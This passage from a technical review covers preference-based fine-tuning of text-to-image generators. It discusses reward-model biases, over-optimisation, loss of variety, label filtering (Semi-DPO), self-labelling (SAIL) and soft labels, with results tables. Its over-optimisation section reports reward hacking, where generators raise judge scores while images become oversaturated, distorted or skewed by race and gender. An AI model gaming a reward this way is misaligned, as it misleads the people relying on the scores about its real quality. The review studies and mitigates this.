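Suppose half of the reference model's images are glossy, and the judge scores glossy images one point higher than equally good plain ones. With β = 1, the best generator makes glossy images 73% of the time. With β = 0.5 the share is 88%, and with β = 0.1 it is over 99.99%. Hard labels can raise the share further, because if the judge picks the glossy image in every pair, the Diffusion-DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

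A developer who knows about a bias can correct the scores for it. Mannering and colleagues added a multiple of each face's predicted attractiveness to its score, choosing the multiple that made the adjusted score depend least on attractiveness. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The method requires a way to measure the unwanted quality, and it would give wrong scores for prompts that ask for an attractive person.

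### Over-optimisation

Among ordinary images, a higher score usually means a better image, but some unusual images get scores that are far too high. Optimising a generator more strongly for high scores makes it more likely to produce these images. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) calls the resulting failure reward hacking and defines it as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse or to have undesirable patterns.

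Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Janus-Pro, which generates images piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, rather than by diffusion. They trained it by reinforcement learning against different judges, then had GPT-4o score its images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version.

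| Judges used in training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPSv2 and an object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPSv2, detector and artefact judge | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training on HPSv2 alone made the images more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. A reward model that harms one generator in this way can still help a weaker one. The same training improved all three qualities in the 1-billion-parameter version, which started from much lower scores.

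Hong and colleagues' generators made oversaturated pictures when trained on HPSv2, and simple scenes centred on one object when trained on the object detector. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared with every judge. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs in which only one image had such faults. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs and the LAION aesthetic predictor in 42%, so neither reliably penalises these faults. ImageReward did better, with 68%.

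A generator can over-optimise even when it is trained on fixed pairs. In the inpainting experiments described earlier, the scores GPT-4 gave fell late in training when HPSv2 had supplied the labels. A developer can stop training before this happens, but only by tracking quality with something other than the reward model that supplied the labels. Stopping early also does not remove the cause of over-optimisation, as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* points out.

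### Loss of variety

A generator can lose variety even if the reward model is perfect. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, proved that a generator trained only to maximise its average reward should end up making a single image for each prompt. The average reward cannot exceed the best image's reward, and if one image scores highest, the generator reaches that maximum only by producing it every time. The β penalty prevents complete collapse because, with it, the best generator can still make any image that the reference model makes.

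The right penalty strength is hard to find. Jena and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL against PickScore and HPSv2, passing the gradient of the score back into the generator. Without a penalty, SDXL's images of "an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn" varied little in pose or background. With PickScore, a penalty strength of 10 worked well for SDXL but made Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1, break down. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours to try.

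Their remedy needs no further training. Early denoising steps settle the broad layout of an image and late ones add detail, so Jena and colleagues let the original generator control the early steps and gradually handed over to the fine-tuned one:

noise estimate = γ(t) · original + (1 − γ(t)) · fine-tuned

Here γ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the clean image. Participants in a 36-person study found the results more varied and of higher quality than those of the fine-tuned generator alone. In principle, the method would also work after Diffusion-DPO, since it needs only the two networks' noise estimates.

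Newer generators and judges have the same problem. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and found that reinforcement learning against a reward model raised preference scores but made the style of the images more uniform. Average scores do not measure this loss of variety, because a judge scores each image separately. Adding more judges of the same kind does not preserve variety either.

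### Unsafe and skewed content

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ReNO to test what several reward models favour in pictures of people. The prompts described everyday scenes, such as a person holding a phone. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual. Averaged over three generators, the increase was 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men.

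They also used prompts that did not mention race or gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". They chose starting noise that produced a person from a particular group, then optimised the image for one judge's score. After optimisation, the classifier labelled 89.2% of the images that had shown a non-White person as White with HPSv2, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Images of White people almost always stayed in that category. Images of Black, Latino and Asian people changed category less often when the team minimised the score instead, so the shift reflects how the judges score images and isn't just a side effect of altering the noise. The exact percentages are less certain because the classifier relied on CLIP.

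In sets of images that differed mainly in a person's race and gender, HPSv2 and ImageReward gave White people the highest average rank, even for prompts such as "dishonest". Reward models also tended to give higher scores to the gender that makes up most of an occupation's workforce in the United States.

Some of this probably comes from the training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite earlier work that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic. They also cite *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), which found gender and racial preferences in the data used to train HPS and PickScore and studied how they pass into video generators. The starting network may also contribute, because CLIP shows a weaker form of the same racial shift without preference training.

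### Why fixed pairs expose fewer of a judge's flaws

In reinforcement learning, the generator makes a batch of images, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of image more likely in the next batch. If images with a rare fault score highly, the fault becomes more common, and training then has more chances to reinforce it. Methods that use the reward model's gradient can find such faults even faster, because the gradient shows which changes to an image would raise its score.

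With Diffusion-DPO on fixed pairs, every image exists before training starts, so a flaw in the judge can affect a label only if one of those images triggers it. A hard label also discards the size of the score, so an image that the judge greatly overrates still counts as just one win. Developers can inspect the winning images before training.

*Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* reports a small comparison of two ways to train Stable Diffusion 2.1. In one, the generator made 100 images per prompt once, then trained on the ten with the highest rewards. In the other, it trained by reinforcement learning, generating new images throughout. Both used the same combination of ImageReward and PickScore as the reward.

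Three annotators compared the results with those of the original generator and of generators tuned on a single judge. Training on the fixed set won about twice as many comparisons on match to the prompt as it lost, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning improved the match even more but made image quality worse. The team suspects that its reward mostly measured match to the prompt, and that reinforcement learning, as the stronger method, increased the match in ways that reduced quality. The test supports the general argument, but it covered only 30 prompts and did not use Diffusion-DPO for the fixed set, so it doesn't show how large the difference would be.

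Training on fixed pairs can also change how the generator makes kinds of image that appear in none of the pairs, and no label corrects any faults that result.

The advantage shrinks if a developer repeats the process, using the fine-tuned generator to make new pairs and the same judge to label them. Each round gives the judge images that have already moved towards its taste. The effect compounds if the latest generator also becomes the new reference model. After k rounds, the best generator is

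p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp( k · r(x) / β )

where p_ref is the original reference model. In the example with glossy images and β = 1, the share of glossy images goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Five rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same result as one round at β = 0.2. Keeping the original reference model stops this compounding, though the judge still has to label images increasingly unlike those it was trained on.

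This calculation assumes ideal training, so real training rounds could move a generator more or less. But as described earlier, colours became oversaturated when PickScore chose the best image over several rounds of refinement, which suggests that the effect is real.

### Do ensembles prevent over-optimisation?

The most detailed tests use language models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of people, to choose between pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The team used these choices to train five much smaller reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the team first flipped 25% of the choices to imitate human disagreement.

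They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In the first test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to a prompt and the ensemble picked the best. The large reward model scored the ensembles' picks about 30% higher than those of a single small reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, quality eventually fell when the ensemble used the average, but not when it used either of the other two methods.

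The second test used reinforcement learning to train the language model. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty (0.01) for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty of 0.2, which also made the final answers worse. Adding a fourth reward model helped noticeably in many cases, but adding a fifth made little further difference.

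These results are encouraging, but Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, and random errors are the kind that ensembles are best at removing. They did not test a labeller with a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers regardless of quality.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model from scratch five times, then trained five reward models from each result, giving 25 for each task and model size. Two of the three tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts, used human preferences. The third was writing factually accurate summaries. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged as reinforcement learning changed the generator's outputs, especially between reward models built from different initial training runs.

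An ensemble can use that disagreement. When a single reward model of the largest size picked the best of several Reddit summaries, its choice beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles built from the same starting copy and 90% for ensembles built from different ones. Reinforcement learning still led to over-optimisation, most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles built from different copies.

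Some faults went undetected by every reward model in the ensemble. About 8% of the helpful answers in the human data were in list form, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the generator's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the generator was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models disagree about cases near the limits of their training data, but may all make the same mistake, and so agree, about outputs very unlike that data.

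*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches the same conclusion mathematically: if an ensemble's members share a bias, adding more of them brings training closer to the biased goal instead of the true one. Ensembles of image judges risk the same failure, since several popular judges give higher scores to attractive faces.

### Tests of ensembles on image generators

The image experiments are less complete. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* uses two safeguards together. One compares an image's score for the actual prompt with its scores for similar but wrong prompts, such as "three dogs" instead of "two dogs", and lowers the reward when the scores are close. The other combines ImageReward with PickScore.

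To test the reward, the team asked people whether images matched their prompts. PickScore alone gave a matching image a higher score than a non-matching one 76.4% of the time. Comparing prompts raised this to 78.0%, and adding the ensemble raised it to 82.2%. But the fine-tuning experiments did not test the ensemble separately, so they do not show how much it reduced over-optimisation.

When Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, adding an object detector to HPSv2 reversed the fall in realism, but the images were still oversaturated and contained distorted objects. The team then added a third judge to detect these faults, a version of Qwen2.5-VL whose instructions they had tuned on about 200 labelled images. Realism rose further, from 0.570 to 0.647, while aesthetic quality fell from 0.676 to 0.588. The third judge helped because it could detect a fault that the other two did not. By contrast,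 in the SD-Turbo experiments described earlier, adding an aesthetic predictor to CLIP and PickScore lowered the HPSv2 score.

### Real images as an alternative signal

Another option is to rely less on judges. Chen and colleagues built preference pairs from professional photographs without asking anyone to compare images. For each photograph, software found the most eye-catching region, and an old inpainting model redrew it, usually making it worse. The researchers then labelled the original as the preferred image in the pair.

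Training had two stages. The first taught the generator to favour the photographs over its own images, and the second applied Diffusion-DPO to the constructed pairs. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. DeQA is a model that rates image quality.

| Training data | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
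| 512 pairs from photographs | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

Training on the 512 pairs gave better results on all three measures than training on the full human-labelled dataset, which slightly lowered image quality as measured by DeQA. Eighteen people who compared images for 60 prompts also preferred the generator trained on photographs. Applying the method after reinforcement learning made the lighting and colours look more natural and the style less uniform.

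The method still depends on a reward model, because PickScore selected the 512 photographs. The HPSv3 score may also be inflated, since HPSv3's training data included photographs from the same collection. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised the HPSv3 score from 5.98 to 6.83, the second alone raised it only to 6.11, and the two together raised it to 7.33. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the first stage, in which the generator learns what good images look like, and less from the second, which compares them with damaged copies.

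The good images can also be AI-generated. When Chen and colleagues replaced photographs with popular images from Civitai, a site for sharing AI-generated pictures, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher on all six of their automatic measures. This matters for logos or anime, where photographs are poor examples and a developer would need good work in the right style. A collection of such work would pass on its curator's taste, just as a judge passes on the taste in its training data.

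## How can doubtful labels be filtered out before training?

A filter drops the labels most likely to be wrong, and the generator trains on the rest. A label is usually considered doubtful when the two images' scores are close, the judges disagree, or the generator's own ranking has a small margin. The main image studies filter human labels, so their results apply only partly to labels from an ensemble. A filter can also remove particular styles and tastes along with the errors.

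### Keeping pairs with a wide score gap

The simplest filter uses one reward model to measure how far apart two images are. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave every pair in Pick-a-Pic v2 an importance score:

importance = | r(w) − r(l) | + 0.5 × prompt quality + 0.5 × log( distance to neighbouring prompts )

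Here r is the PickScore. GPT-3.5 rated each prompt's quality from 0 to 10, marking down prompts with typos or harmful content. The last term favours prompts unlike the others. Yang and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-scoring pairs out of about 850,000, usually at most five per prompt.

Training SDXL on those pairs took 18 GPU-hours, against 1,760 for the full dataset. On 400 prompts, human annotators preferred the generator trained on filtered data 54.8% of the time and the one trained on the full dataset 37.0% of the time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter, because the full-data generator was a previously published version of SDXL with different training settings.

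Tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 give better evidence that the choice of pairs matters. Random pairs gave worse results than filtered ones, and pairs with the smallest score gaps gave the worst. Performance rose as the filter kept more pairs, up to 5,000, and then fell. The tests used PickScore both to choose the pairs and to measure the results, so they probably overstate the filter's benefit.

The formula uses the absolute gap, so it ignores which image the person chose. A pair can stay in the dataset with its human label even if the person picked an image that PickScore rates far below the other. The filter therefore selects pairs whose scores clearly differ, without checking the labels. With pseudo-labels, the same reward model could supply both the gap and the label, and there would be no human choice to check it against.

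A developer could also select pairs first and buy human labels only for those. At five cents each, 5,000 labels would cost $250. Yang and colleagues didn't test this. PickScore was also trained on human choices from the dataset it was filtering, so it might select pairs less well from unfamiliar images.

### Semi-DPO: keeping only unanimous pairs

Semi-DPO (Liu et al., ICLR 2026) filters labels by agreement, then tries to reuse the pairs it filtered out.

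The filter uses five models: PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. A pair counts as clean only if all five score the image the person chose above the other. Of the 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2, 176,999 (21%) pass. Five independent coin tosses would all match the human choice on 3% of pairs.

Semi-DPO treats the remaining 674,294 pairs as unlabelled and ignores the human choice in each. It does this whether one of the five judges disagrees with the person or all five do.

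### Why disputed labels can slow training

As described earlier, one overall verdict trains the generator towards the winner's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Liu and colleagues express this as a conflict between gradients. Take a single quality, such as composition. Let p_a be the share of pairs in which the labelled winner has the better composition, and p_c the share in which it has the worse. An ideal update for composition would always favour the better-composed image. The actual update pushes in that direction for the first share of pairs and against it for the second. If m_a and m_c are the average sizes of these pushes, Liu and colleagues' result is

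variance of the push ≥ p_a · p_c · ( m_a + m_c )²

Suppose each label pushes the model towards or away from better composition, and every push has size 1. Reducing the share of labels that conflict with composition from 30% to 10% raises the average push towards better composition from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the variance from 0.84 to 0.36. Composition therefore improves faster and more steadily.

The formula measures inconsistency rather than error. If every label favours the worse composition, the pushes are all in the same direction and the product p_a · p_c falls to zero. Averaging over a large batch also removes much of the variance. If one image has better composition and the other has better detail, no single label is right for both, and reversing the label only moves the conflict from detail to composition.

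### Relabelling at each timestep

Semi-DPO lets the winner depend on the timestep. Noise hides detail before it hides layout, so one image can win at noisy timesteps for its layout and the other at cleaner timesteps for its detail.

Liu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They train the generator with ordinary Diffusion-DPO on 173,007 of the clean pairs and hold back 3,992 for validation.
2. The trained generator compares the images in each disputed pair at different timesteps. The sign of its margin gives the winner, and the size gives its confidence.
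3. They divide the timesteps into intervals, each with its own threshold, and accept a label only if the margin exceeds the threshold for its interval.
4. They retrain the generator on the clean pairs and the accepted labels, then repeat from step 2 with new thresholds.

The loss has a part for each set of pairs:

L = L_clean + L_disputed

L_disputed = E[ 1( |z_old(t)| > τ(t) ) · ( −log sigmoid( z_new(t) ) ) ]

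L_clean is the usual Diffusion-DPO loss with human labels. In the other part, z_old(t) is the previous round's margin at timestep t, and τ(t) is the threshold for the interval containing t. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the margin passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. z_new(t) is the current generator's margin in favour of the image that the previous round ranked first.

Here is an invented example for a pair of images, A and B. A positive margin favours A.

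| Timesteps | Old margin | Threshold | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly noise | +1.2 | 0.8 | A wins |
| Middle | +0.3 | 0.7 | None |
| Nearly clean | −0.9 | 0.6 | B wins |

The thresholds differ because the accuracy of the generator's labels varies with the timestep. Nobody labels composition and detail separately, so the method depends on noise to separate the two. The clean pairs can't teach this separation directly, since each pair has the same winner at every timestep.

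### What Semi-DPO achieved

The table gives the automatic scores that Liu and colleagues report for versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2 prompts. Diffusion-KTO is a rival method that learns from single images marked as good or bad.

| Training | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.139 | 0.246 | 20.862 | 12.211 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.339 | 0.259 | 21.308 | 12.739 |
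| Diffusion-KTO | 0.690 | 0.284 | 21.454 | 13.016 |
| Semi-DPO, clean pairs only | 0.569 | 0.269 | 21.493 | 13.039 |
| Semi-DPO, one round of relabelling | 0.798 | 0.284 | 21.892 | 13.495 |
| Semi-DPO, two rounds | 0.816 | 0.287 | 21.945 | 13.514 |

Training on the clean pairs alone gave higher scores than Diffusion-DPO. The first round of relabelling then raised the ImageReward score by about the same amount again and the other scores by more than the clean pairs had, while the second round added little. So the disputed pairs were useful once they had new labels. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that a generator can learn from conflicting pairs if training keeps the different qualities separate.

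Three of the four measures overlap with the reward models that chose the clean pairs. The fourth, MPS, was not used to choose them, and its score also rose. But Diffusion-KTO nearly matched the final HPSv2.1 score without this filter, so the choice of loss may matter as much as the choice of labels.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of judges. The scores below are not comparable with those above, apparently because they come from different prompts.

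| Judges in the filter | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and LAION predictor | 0.417 | 0.267 | 21.099 | 10.399 |
| Plus HPSv2 | 0.469 | 0.270 | 21.143 | 10.454 |
| Plus ImageReward | 0.499 | 0.271 | 21.127 | 10.477 |
| Plus PickScore | 0.563 | 0.273 | 21.153 | 10.554 |

The full panel did best on every measure, but scores did not always rise when a model was added. PickScore fell from 21.143 to 21.127 when ImageReward was added to the panel. All the PickScore differences are small, and the table gives no margins of error. The gains on ImageReward are larger. Adding PickScore to the panel raised the ImageReward score by 0.064, while adding ImageReward itself raised it by 0.030, so the gains don't come only from using the same model to label and to evaluate.

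For SDXL, the results are mixed. T2I-CompBench++ tests whether images show the attributes and arrangements that the prompts specify.

| T2I-CompBench++ test | Diffusion-DPO | Semi-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.694 | 0.662 |
| Shape | 0.531 | 0.508 |
| Texture | 0.613 | 0.573 |
| Position in the picture | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Position in depth | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| Number of objects | 0.530 | 0.541 |
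| Complex prompts | 0.353 | 0.373 |

Semi-DPO trails on colour, shape and texture by 0.02 to 0.04, and its leads elsewhere are at most 0.02. On GenEval, however, it leads on colour, scoring 86.2 against 85.1 for single coloured objects and 22.0 against 18.6 when each object had to have its own colour. Its overall GenEval score is clearly higher than Diffusion-DPO's on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 (47.3 against 43.0), but not on SDXL (58.4 against 58.0).

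### Noisy labels and scarce labels are different problems

Semi-DPO needs no additional human annotation, as Liu and colleagues emphasise, but it starts with a human label for all 851,293 pairs and then sets most of those labels aside. A developer couldn't save money by buying labels for only the clean fifth of the pairs, because the filter uses the human choice to tell which pairs are clean. Semi-DPO therefore addresses noise in existing labels but doesn't solve a shortage of labels.

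Relying on the judges' unanimous votes alone would avoid the cost of human labels, but when judges share errors, these votes can be little more accurate than a single judge's, as an earlier section showed. Another option, which SAIL comes closer to, is to collect a small set of human labels and apply only the relabelling stage to the remaining pairs.

### SAIL: a generator that labels its own images

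He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, start with 50,000 human-labelled pairs, chosen at random from Pick-a-Pic v2. That is about 6% of the dataset. They use Diffusion-DPO to train a generator on these pairs, then repeat four steps:

1. The generator makes eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts.
2. It scores each image by how much better it now denoises that image than the original generator does, averaged over ten random draws of timestep and noise.
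3. The highest- and lowest-scoring images for each prompt become a preference pair.
4. The generator trains on a mix of these pairs and the original human ones.

He, Fu and colleagues give the ratio of human to generated pairs as 0.25, which probably means one human pair for every four generated ones. SAIL has no confidence threshold, but it pairs the best and worst of eight images, which tends to avoid near-ties. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

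| Training | Human pairs | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | −0.013 | 20.62 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO | about 850,000 | 0.206 | 21.07 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| SAIL, human pairs only | 50,000 | 0.072 | 20.80 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, one round | 50,000 | 0.114 | 20.89 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| SAIL, two rounds | 50,000 | 0.173 | 20.95 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
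| SAIL, three rounds | 50,000 | 0.233 | 21.00 | 5.49 | 26.75 |

SAIL ends slightly above full-data Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward and HPSv2, slightly below it on PickScore, and level with it on the aesthetic score. The pattern is much the same on SDXL after two rounds, where SAIL scores 0.984 on ImageReward against 0.934 for Diffusion-DPO, and 22.51 on PickScore against 22.59. These are all automatic scores, and people may not be able to see the differences.

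A generator can improve by following its own ranking because its labels apply what it learned from the human pairs to new prompts and to its own current images. These labels add no new human judgement, so the gains should depend on the human data, and the results suggest that they do. When He, Fu and colleagues started from a generator trained on all of Pick-a-Pic v2, two rounds raised its ImageReward score by 0.225. When they started from one trained on 50,000 pairs, two rounds raised the score by 0.101. The comparison is rough because the two experiments drew their new prompts from different sources.

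Part of the gain may also come from repeated training on the human pairs, since each round includes them again. The main comparison does not include a version trained for equally long on the 50,000 pairs alone.

He, Fu and colleagues also compared the generator's labels with labels from an aesthetic predictor. After one round, the predictor's labels gave a higher aesthetic score than the generator's (5.53 against 5.46), but lower scores on ImageReward (0.094 against 0.114) and HPSv2 (26.35 against 26.49). Self-labelling gave more balanced results, but the experiment didn't include an ensemble, which would have been a stronger alternative.

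### How self-training reinforces its own errors

Training a generator on its own labels reinforces its mistakes, because those labels always agree with its current ranking. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Suppose the generator's margin favours the worse image of a pair by 1. A correct human label would push the margin back towards zero, with a slope of 0.73, but the generator's own label pushes it further in the wrong direction, with a slope of 0.27. In the next round, the generator is more confident in the same mistake, so the label passes a stricter threshold. The error also spreads to similar images.

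With a fixed reference model, updates from a labelled pair become weaker as its margin grows. SAIL loses this protection because it uses the latest generator as the reference for each round of training. Every margin then restarts at zero, where the loss has a slope of 0.5 for any label.

Pham and colleagues argue that a biased labeller's errors tend to go in one direction, so mixing its labels with human ones biases the estimate of the true loss. A later section describes their test of self-training.

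A confidence threshold doesn't remove this bias and can even strengthen it. Suppose a generator's margin is the sum of a difference in real quality and a difference in glossiness, and that people don't care about gloss. If the two differences are independent and follow the same normal distribution, keeping the most confident share s of labels gives an accuracy of 1 − s/4:

| Share of labels kept | Correct labels | Glossier image wins |
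|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

With perfect labels, the glossier image would win 50% of the time. The filter raises accuracy, but it also means that gloss predicts the winner as well as quality does. A generator trained on the top 20% would have little evidence that quality matters and gloss does not. The same calculation applies to filtering by the score gap of a reward model with this bias.

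Mixing in human pairs gives the generator some labels that may differ from its own. When He, Fu and colleagues left them out of SAIL's second round, PickScore fell from 20.89 to 20.86 instead of rising to 20.95. ImageReward and HPSv2 still rose, but less than with human pairs. The generator also made similar images from different random starting noise, gave inflated scores to its own images and became less accurate as a judge. Even with human pairs, the last round lowered ImageReward from 0.320 to 0.307 and left PickScore almost unchanged in a separate test on PartiPrompts, another standard set of prompts.

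### Confidence thresholds in language models

The effect of a confidence threshold is clearer in research on language models. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on a small labelled set and used it to label the remaining pairs of answers. They kept labels with a confidence of at least 0.8, retrained the model and repeated the process. They explain that a model trained on all its own labels ends up performing the same as it did at the start.

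They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of human-checked comparisons.

| Reward model | Human labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | One quarter | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | One sixteenth | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |

Both models came within a few points of the accuracy they reached with all the human labels. The smaller model also became better calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

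Self-training can make a bias worse even as average accuracy rises. He, Wang and colleagues also applied it to PairRM, an existing reward model, without adding any human labels. PairRM's average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 70.1%, but its accuracy on one group of difficult conversations fell from near chance (53.3%) to below chance (43.0%). The preferred answers in this group tend to be simpler, while those in another group tend to be longer. They warn that early errors can spread when the first model has too few labels, although they expect the threshold to limit this substantially.

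A confidence threshold of 0.8 is useful only if labels with 0.8 confidence are right about 80% of the time. In Diffusion-DPO, confidence also depends on β. With β = 2000, the example pair in the first section has a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject it. With β = 5000, the same denoising errors give a margin of 2.5 and a confidence of 0.92, so the pair would pass. A developer therefore can't reuse a threshold from another study without checking it against human labels.

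Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, set the threshold from a small human set instead. Their method, SSPO, labels single answers as winners or losers. It estimates how the language model's implicit rewards are distributed among human-labelled winners and losers, then picks the threshold δ that minimises the expected share of mistakes:

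R(δ) = P(win) · P( r < δ | win ) + P(lose) · P( r > δ | lose )

SSPO labels an unlabelled answer a winner if its reward r is above a threshold δ, and a loser otherwise. It keeps answers close to the threshold, so δ does not filter out doubtful labels. Instead, training relies on human labels at first and gradually gives more weight to the pseudo-labels as the reward distributions of winners and losers separate.

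Lee, Lim and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, one threshold can separate every labelled winner from every labelled loser with high probability. For a 95% guarantee with 611 pairs, if rewards are normally distributed with equal spread, the average rewards of winners and losers would have to be about nine standard deviations apart. In practice the two distributions overlap, especially early in training, and some labels will be wrong.

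SSPO still gave strong results for one model, Mistral-7B. Trained with 611 human pairs and 20,786 unlabelled answers, the model won 26.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers and the score corrects for their length. The best rival method reached 18.2% with the same human pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. For Llama3-8B, SSPO reached 14.8% with 611 pairs, about the same as the best rival's 14.9%. The unlabelled answers came from a dataset of good example answers, so part of the benefit may come from the extra examples and not from accurate labels.

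In more recent work on language models, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) leaves out pairs on which the model isn't confident enough in either direction, but only from the part of training that learns how to weight the data. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or really a tie. The tie category is useful for images too, because reversing the label of two equally good images doesn't make it right.

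### What a filter discards

Filtering by score gap or by agreement among reward models favours easy pairs, and a generator that already ranks these correctly learns little from them. The close pairs it removes may contain the distinctions the generator still has to learn, and such pairs are common when both images come from the same generator.

Discarding pairs also wastes images, which cost far more than the reward models' labels in Syn-Pic. A filter that kept one pair in five would require about five times as many images for the same number of pairs, raising Syn-Pic's image cost from $186 to roughly $930.

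Filtering also changes which prompts remain. When Yang and colleagues selected pairs by score gap alone, the average prompt quality fell from 6.81 to 5.71, and the prompts' vocabulary became less varied. Their formula therefore also includes terms for prompt quality and diversity. Without the diversity term, the generator was worse at drawing a raccoon in the style of Van Gogh or abstract cubism. The quality term reduced harmful content. For three neutral prompts about women and girls, the generator trained on all of Pick-a-Pic v2 produced more harmful images than the original generator, while the one trained on the filtered pairs produced fewer.

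Filtering is particularly likely to discard preferences for unusual styles. Yang and colleagues observe that pairs with a small PickScore gap usually differ only in style, so a gap filter mostly removes evidence about which styles people prefer. A unanimity filter also biases the remaining pairs towards the reward models' preferences. The winner has the higher LAION score in only about half of the pairs in Pick-a-Pic, but in every pair in Semi-DPO's clean set, because the filter requires it. Training on the clean set therefore teaches the generator to favour high LAION scores, a preference that the human labels hardly show. This may partly explain why Semi-DPO raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 5.90, compared with 5.71 for Diffusion-DPO.

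Minority tastes can disappear in the same way. Suppose 70% of people prefer a detailed style and 30% a plain one. If training uses all their labels, the loss is lowest when the generator gives the detailed image a probability of 0.7, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85. If every judge prefers detail, a unanimity filter removes all the votes for the plain style, so training on the remaining labels keeps pushing the margin upwards.

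*α-DPO* (Li, Yang and colleagues) counts both mislabelled pairs and "individual preference pairs" as noise. This makes sense for a generator that should follow majority taste, but not for one that should serve people with different tastes. A filter that only compares one human vote with the judges' scores can't distinguish a careless click from an unusual preference. Repeated judgements could help, because a person with unusual taste will tend to make the same kind of choice again, while careless errors should show no pattern.

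## How can doubtful labels be weighted instead of discarded?

A developer can keep every pair and limit the influence of the doubtful labels. One way is to replace the win-or-lose label with a probability, which limits the target margin. Another is to multiply the pair's loss by a weight, which changes how strongly the pair affects the generator. Much of this research was done on language models. The formulas carry over to Diffusion-DPO because its loss depends on the margin in the same way, but the experimental results are weaker evidence for image generators.

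### How a soft label limits the margin

Suppose four of five judges prefer image A to image B, and the developer uses the vote share of 0.8 as the label z. As the first section explained, the slope of the loss is G − z, where G is the probability that the generator gives A. Training therefore raises the margin while G is below z, lowers it while G is above z, and settles at a margin of log(z / (1 − z)), which is 1.39 for z = 0.8. With a hard label, z is 1 and the slope never reaches zero.

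| Margin in favour of A | Slope with a hard label | Slope with z = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| 1 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| 1.39 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

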